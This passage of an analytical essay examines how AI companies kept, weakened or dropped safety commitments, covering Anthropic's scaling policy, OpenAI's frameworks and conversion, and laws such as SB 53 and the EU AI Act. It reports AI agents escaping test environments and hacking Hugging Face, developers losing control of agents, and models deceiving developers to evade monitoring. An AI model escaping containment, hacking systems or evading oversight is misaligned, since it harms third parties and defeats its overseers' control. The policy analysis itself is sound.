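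These arguments are reasonable but have gaps. A single thief can sell or publish the weights, giving many people an unguarded model. The standard still covered criminal gangs, and one obvious way for a gang to steal the weights is to hijack the account of an employee who has access. Anthropic also didn't disclose how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, and the size of the change depends on whether that was a handful or most of the technical staff.

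Anthropic lowered its security standard the week before the old one was due to take effect. It had little need to do this if its security already met the old standard, and critics suspected that it did not. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was ever in breach, and it could have been using interim measures, but outsiders had no way to check.

Both readings are probably right. Anthropic did most of what it had promised, at real expense, and exempted itself from a part that would have been hard to do. It could do this because its policy let the board approve a change that took effect immediately. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before rule changes take effect would have been far too long for AI, but even a one-month delay would have forced Anthropic to either release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or wait.

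### Smaller promises that Anthropic missed or dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for it, before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. It said that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in levels, so it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete reported the change as a broken promise and pointed out that Anthropic's main page of past versions didn't clearly mention it, although a marked-up document linked from that page did.

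Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set thresholds for the next level. It did set them, but it still didn't list the safeguards ASL-4 would require for weapons, or the warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. The point of defining ASL-4 early was to settle the rules before they became expensive to follow, but Anthropic reached ASL-3 with part of that work undone.

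Obsolete also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to have appointed three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but that in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests weren't designed to provide the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It then relaxed both the deadline and the margin in the 2024 version of the policy, justifying the longer deadline by saying that the extra three days had produced better tests. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this information, but a company can make itself look compliant by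 loosening each rule it misses.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version tracked three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, one of the original four categories. It also described when OpenAI might accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor.

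Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

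OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which covered rivals who were merely "on track" to pass a threshold. In the earlier example of two companies that each see the other about to release, both could use Anthropic's clause and go ahead. Under OpenAI's conditions, each would first have to confirm that the other had already built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. This would be difficult to confirm if the rival hadn't released the model.

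The last condition only requires OpenAI to do better than the careless rival, so the most careless company in the industry could end up setting the minimum. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, and its chief executive makes the final decision on safeguards. A company losing customers to a less careful competitor will find it easy to believe that the competitor has already done the damage.

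### Compliance with the White House commitments

These cases involve a few companies that attracted attention. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all sixteen companies that had signed the eight voluntary commitments of 2023. Seven signed that July, eight in September, and Apple the following year.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

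The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent, and Apple scored 13.3 percent. Signing early probably doesn't explain the July group's higher average, because six of its seven companies were large developers that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the September average.

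Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it reports.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models automatically got full marks.

A company that scored zero may have kept its commitment without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got its point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof, such as a public report after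 six months. Even that wouldn't show whether the commitment had changed a company's behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute looks beyond company documents when compiling its AI Safety Index, so it could mark Meta down in the 2026 edition for undermining its own whistleblowing policy. Wang and colleagues' method would miss that kind of gap between policy and practice. But the index grades companies on how safe their practices are, so a company that promised very little could keep all its promises and still score badly.

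### Were expensive promises kept less often?

If companies keep promises only when it suits them, the ones that cost revenue or time should have fared worse. These are the clearest cases from the period:

| Promise | Main cost of keeping it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for safety research | A fifth of its 2023 computing power | Never close; team disbanded within a year |
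| OpenAI: thorough tests of GPT-4o | Possibly a later launch | Tests done, reportedly in a hurry |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Over 100 controls and higher running costs | Kept, after narrowing the standard |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Staff time | About three weeks late |
| Sixteen Seoul signatories: publish a framework | Staff time | Ten had published by December 2025 |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | Staff time | Three days late once; deadline then extended |
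| Anthropic: define ASL-4 tests in advance | Staff time, and less freedom later | Dropped |

Companies also fell short on all four promises that required little of them, so the simple version of the theory fails here. The size of the failures fits the theory better. Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days and Google missed a publication date by three weeks, while OpenAI's safety team reportedly got a tenth or less of what it was promised.

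Seven cases are too few to show whether companies are more likely to break expensive promises. If companies had broken exactly three of the seven, and those were the three expensive ones, that would be fairly good evidence, because it would happen by chance only once in 35 times. The actual results are much messier, and counting the GPT-4o tests differently would change them. The sample is also biased because journalists write about broken promises and have less reason to report kept ones, such as OpenAI's precautionary use of its stricter biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

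The White House study has more data and weakly supports the same conclusion. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. Only two had tested for every risk that the commitments listed, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from insiders. But security work is both expensive and secret, so a low score could reflect the expense or the secrecy. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, although that would have been fairly cheap.

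Cost also can't explain why the two most expensive promises ended differently. Anthropic had said in advance which model abilities would trigger its safeguards, what the safeguards had to achieve, and what it would have to stop doing if they weren't in place. OpenAI, by contrast, hadn't told its own researchers how to calculate the 20 percent it had promised.

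## 2025 to 2026: State officials and legislators give company promises legal force

OpenAI lost staff and goodwill when it broke its pledge on computing power, but it paid no fine. In October 2025 it made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could take it to court. They had asked for the commitments in return for not objecting to OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A month earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

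### The conditions on OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and it agreed.

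The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, and the conversion removed the caps on their profits. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, though neither state's document gives it the sole power to do so. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or be sold.

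Directors of a PBC normally balance shareholders' interests against the public's. On safety and security issues, the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's PBC allows directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under this rule, the invented company's directors would ignore the lost profit of 30 and count only the 108 of harm that a pause would prevent. A shareholder who sued over the lost profit would have a very weak case.

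The rule has a gap, because directors can still treat profit as a means to the mission. A director could argue that OpenAI can't make AI safe for humanity unless it stays ahead of careless rivals, which takes revenue. Some directors would believe this sincerely, and nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether they had considered the mission or the share price. The rule's scope is also unclear. The campaign Not For Private Gain noted that "safety and security issues" include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of the phrase.

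### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the PBC's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release, so OpenAI can't avoid the committee's oversight by raising a threshold.

OpenAI also agreed by contract to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle this, because it predates the conversion.

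There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up a model at other times. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to the compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony partly answers a critic named Weissman, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted when the states approved the conversion. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, or for how long. Executives also have little reason to resist a delay of a few days, so withholding a lucrative model for six months would be a much harder test of the committee's power.

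The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can stop the PBC's releases.

A power over releases can also come too late to prevent harm, as when OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while still in testing. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if someone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did.

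### The same people on both boards

At the time of the conversion, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC, which the foundation's board supervised. On most questions, these directors owe a duty to the mission as foundation directors but must weigh shareholders' interests as PBC directors. On safety the two duties coincide, but the directors first have to recognize that a question is about safety. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

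OpenAI had a year to have a second director who sat on the foundation's board but not the PBC's. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", so on a literal reading an existing director should have left the PBC's board, but the two conditions have the same purpose.

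Other safeguards also depend on the people they are supposed to check. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. The PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers train the directors who sit on both boards to keep their duties separate.

OpenAI and California must both consent in writing to end their agreement, which makes it harder to undo than the bet in Schelling's example. The San Francisco Superior Court settles any disputes. Bonta's office must also receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its voting rights, and the office can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. Notice doesn't give the office a veto, so an attorney general who disliked a change would still have to go to court, and a later attorney general might not want to.

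### What the three laws require

The agreements bind only OpenAI, but three laws cover every large developer that works on the most capable models: SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
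|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Broadly the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the Code undertake to; all providers must reduce systemic risks |
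| Amending the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | Give the EU's AI Office the new text and the reasons |
| Who enforces | The attorney general alone | The attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
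| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks, but not contractors | No protection of its own beyond general labour law | EU whistleblower rules, which include contractors |

The European compute threshold, measured in single arithmetic steps during training, is a tenth of California's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security, and risks from models used only internally. The law doesn't set the framework's thresholds or a minimum standard for its mitigations.

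Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own frameworks, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Risk assessments of internal models also became confidential, and companies send only summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

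Another late change narrowed the incidents that companies must report within 15 days. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model hacks another company without hurting anyone, the incident would have to qualify in some other way. For example, it would count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute each part of that definition, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face may not be reportable.

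SB 53's whistleblower protections fill a gap. In May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements came to light. The next month, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter saying that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. The California Assembly quoted the letter in its analysis of an earlier bill. Under SB 53, no contract may stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed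 the employee anyway.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The European rules protect more kinds of workers but will probably help people in Europe more than engineers in San Francisco.

### Rewriting the rule instead of breaking it

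A law that makes a company follow its own rules gives the company a reason to write easier rules. The invented company would lose 22 by pausing, or 5 plus an expected fine of qF by breaking its promise. But it can also amend its framework first and then release the model lawfully, at a cost A in reputation. It will pause only if both alternatives are worse than pausing:

5 + qF > 22 and A > 22.

The company never has to lose more than A, the loss from amending its promise, however large a fine legislators set. If the public hardly notices an amendment, A might be 2 or 3, and a fine of 1,000 would not change the company's decision.

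SB 53 is meant to raise A by making a company explain its changes, but it gives the company 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and the justification. Anthropic's own policy was stricter, requiring publication before a change took effect. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force and Anthropic's policy had contained no publication rule, the company could lawfully have waited until three weeks after the release to disclose the change.

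A company can also lower its legal duty by complying through a separate, weaker document. OpenAI complies with SB 53 and the European Code through its Frontier Governance Framework, which, according to Not For Private Gain, omits the Preparedness Framework's duty to stop development at the Critical level. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with outside testers, but in the newer document it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The newer document also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework applies to internal models as well.

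OpenAI kept the stricter document and put forward a narrower one for the law to enforce, so it didn't have to delete any promises. This could be ordinary legal caution, since any company would hesitate to risk a fine over an experimental policy. But the narrower document, which California can enforce directly, leaves out the promise to stop development, which is the hardest one to keep.

The stricter promises may still have some legal force, because SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could try to penalize the statement. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A more cautious company, however, would respond to the rule by no longer making such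 statements.

New York's law largely copies California's on this point. Its main addition is an oversight office that can write regulations, and so could require more than companies volunteer. The law also requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It does not take effect until 2027, and the office's influence will depend on its staff and their willingness to use its powers.

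The European Union deals with the problem more directly, because the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can't change that duty by rewriting its framework. Signatories of the Code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The wording is general, though, so the Commission's staff will have to decide what counts as adequate mitigation for a model they understand less well than its developer does.

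### What the fines amount to

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized. At that rate, the company takes in SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in about ten and a half minutes, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation in about half an hour. Three percent of its annualized revenue is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue, and California would have to prove 1,500 violations to collect as much.

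OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, The Next Web reported. The European maximum penalty would be lower in practice for a company growing this fast, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year.

The invented company would accept a pause that cost it 30 in lost profit only if it was otherwise sure to pay a fine of more than 17, or about 57 percent of that profit. If the other costs keep the same proportions and the fine is sure to be imposed, California's $1 million fine would justify a pause that cost up to about $1.8 million, and the European fine of $1.5 billion would justify one that cost up to about $2.6 billion. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to OpenAI's revenue, and treat all of that added revenue as profit. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to wait about three hours to avoid the Californian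 fine and about six months to avoid the European one. With an even chance of escaping the fine, the European figure falls to three months.

Beyond the fine itself, a formal finding under SB 53 that a company had broken its own safety rules could alarm customers and investors, and executives dislike being sued even for small sums. Legislators may have counted on these effects, since the law is mainly about transparency. But a company that expects to earn billions from a model will not hold it back for fear of a $1 million fine alone.

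The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market could matter more than its fines. A company can treat a fine as a cost of releasing a model early, but if it loses access to the market, it earns nothing there from the early release.

### Complaints, lawsuits and investigations

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks without applying safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Not For Private Gain mentioned the accusation in its September review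 but reported no penalty.

The dispute shows another advantage companies have when they write their own rules. A company can explain after the fact what it meant by an ambiguous passage in its own framework, whereas it has to guess what a government meant by an ambiguous rule. A court could reject the company's explanation, but only the attorney general can bring SB 53 claims to court.

The Hugging Face hack led to much stronger action. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by citing the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges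 that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI's point about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models. But the reply doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. That allegation depends on what OpenAI promised and what it did.

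The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The invented company would pause if it saw a more than 57 percent chance that a court would take its whole profit of 30 from breaking its promise (5 + 30q > 22). The state wouldn't have to guess the right fine in advance, because the penalty would grow with the profit. The unfair competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalties for 600,000 customers could reach $1.5 billion.

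Four days before Bonta, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for a court order, not money. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. Private groups can't enforce SB 53, but they can sue under the older law if they show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge may also be reluctant to stop an entire industry's research at the request of four organizations.

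In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act applies at all. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests.

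The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were running laboratory tests that went wrong and weren't meant to involve the real world. The Commission can answer that their agents hacked real systems, whatever the companies intended. It can also point out that signatories of the Code agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the companies win, the largest fine in any of these laws won't apply to the stage of development at which the incidents happened. Lawmakers wrote the exemption before models could break out of a laboratory, and they sensibly wanted to keep regulators out of experiments that could affect nobody outside it.

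### Three federal bills

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but its members had made three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so although the regulator could step in against a dangerous model, a developer wouldn't know in advance what it had to achieve. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. If officials do nothing, a company can release its model under SB 53 but would have to wait under Schiff's bill. Having to wait would give the company a strong reason to hand over its test results quickly, but an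 understaffed regulator could hold up harmless models for months.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see ambiguous results before executives had settled on an interpretation. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and companies couldn't escape that liability by amending their safety frameworks. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and companies will probably have released several more major models by then.

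### Objections to regulation

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same limitation. It states that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, and it requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027. Limiting the law to the largest developers is defensible for now, because they usually reach a dangerous ability first and can best afford the paperwork.

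Companies also object to a patchwork of state laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that states must be free to apply existing laws and write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). State laws on catastrophic risk differ less than the companies' objection suggests. New York amended its act to resemble California's SB 53, which overrides local rules within California, and California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. A single national law would still be simpler, but if Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on a replacement, companies' promises would again be voluntary.

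A third objection is that legislators don't know enough to write good technical rules, and that bad rules will outlast the science behind them. SB 53 avoids this by leaving the content to the companies, which can update their frameworks as they learn but can also weaken them. The European approach is harder to evade but requires officials to judge the risks. Neither problem is a reason to have no law, but together they make a strict, permanent rule a poor remedy for companies changing their frameworks too easily.

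The best-supported objection is that legal force makes companies promise less. OpenAI's two frameworks are consistent with this, since the more demanding promises are in the document that carries less legal risk. But a modest promise that a company has to keep can be worth more than an ambitious one that it drops under pressure, especially if the law requires it to promise something. SB 53 does this only for the subjects a framework has to cover, so a company must describe how it will respond to a dangerous model but need not promise to stop.

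## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Keeping the risk from much more capable models low became one of the recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following alone.

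### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

The previous version of the policy opened with Anthropic's public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic deleted that sentence and the safety levels beyond ASL-3. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. The new policy had only a higher threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress into one.

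Anthropic also stopped promising to defend the weights of future models against hackers working for a state. That standard roughly matches Security Level 4, as defined by the research organization RAND, and Anthropic now recommends it to the whole industry. The new policy also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, along with cyberattacks, which Anthropic had assessed without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these omissions, and leaving out cyberattacks looks unwise after the hacking incidents of that summer.

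Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards. It can change the details but promises protection at least as strong, so no existing model lost protection in February. The new policy matters for models that need stronger safeguards than ASL-3. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards for these models and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and has to raise them only if competitors are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead.

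For each dangerous ability, the policy sets out Anthropic's own plan next to its recommendation. This is how they compare in version 3.4, in force since July 2026:

| Ability | What Anthropic will do regardless | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
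| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish what it knows about its models and how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
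| Automating AI research | Pursue its own safety goals and publish the results, with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but it makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research, where the safeguards would cost the most.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the missing promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to get better at breaking through its own weapons classifiers than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran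 from April to September. This was a real research problem with a checkable result, although Anthropic did the checking. Another goal was only to launch projects on unusual security methods. Anthropic met it by April and replaced it with more detailed goals. In October the company added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

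The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It must describe the dangers the company looked at, the test results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argued in eight numbered claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. One claim was that if a model had such goals in every setting and nobody had noticed, Anthropic was only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Anthropic would have had less reason to publish that claim if it had been required to show that its safeguards were adequate.

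### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused also loses its ability to study the most capable models and to influence how others treat them. Anthropic said in February that this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

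The problem grows as the safeguards get stricter. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, but it thought the higher standards might be impossible for one company to meet. RAND describes its Level 5, which would stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer defence of it on the same day, speaking only for himself. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be the same.

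A long pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because a company can be in what he calls a grey zone, where it can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic had been in that zone since May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of helping weapon-makers was high. A company that paused without such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and people might take the next warning less seriously.

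Karnofsky also thought that rigid promises could make a company less safe. The ASL-3 standard made Anthropic put a lot of work into protecting its model weights, and he worried that it had neglected duller improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". If a rule is expensive and achieves little, staff will comply with its wording but ignore its purpose, and many will come to resent safety work in general.

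He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, which were mainly meant to make companies prepare and to give legislators practices to copy. He compares the old policy to running five kilometres to set a world record, and the roadmap to aiming for a personal best, which he says makes most runners faster.

That may be right about goals nobody can reach. But for goals a company can reach at some expense, the example of the invented company suggests that dropping the promise is a real loss. When the company expected to keep a promise to pause, it was willing to spend up to 7.5 on having safeguards ready. Without the promise, if it loses 2 from embarrassment and 8 from harm to itself when it misses a public goal, and the chance of needing the safeguards is still one in four, having them ready is worth only 2.5 to it.

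### What happens to a race when one developer stops

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first published in 2013. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, where s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

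Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a level of safety below s − Δ, which is also the most it can hope to gain. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore hold back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. A bigger lead or less enmity would make it more careful.

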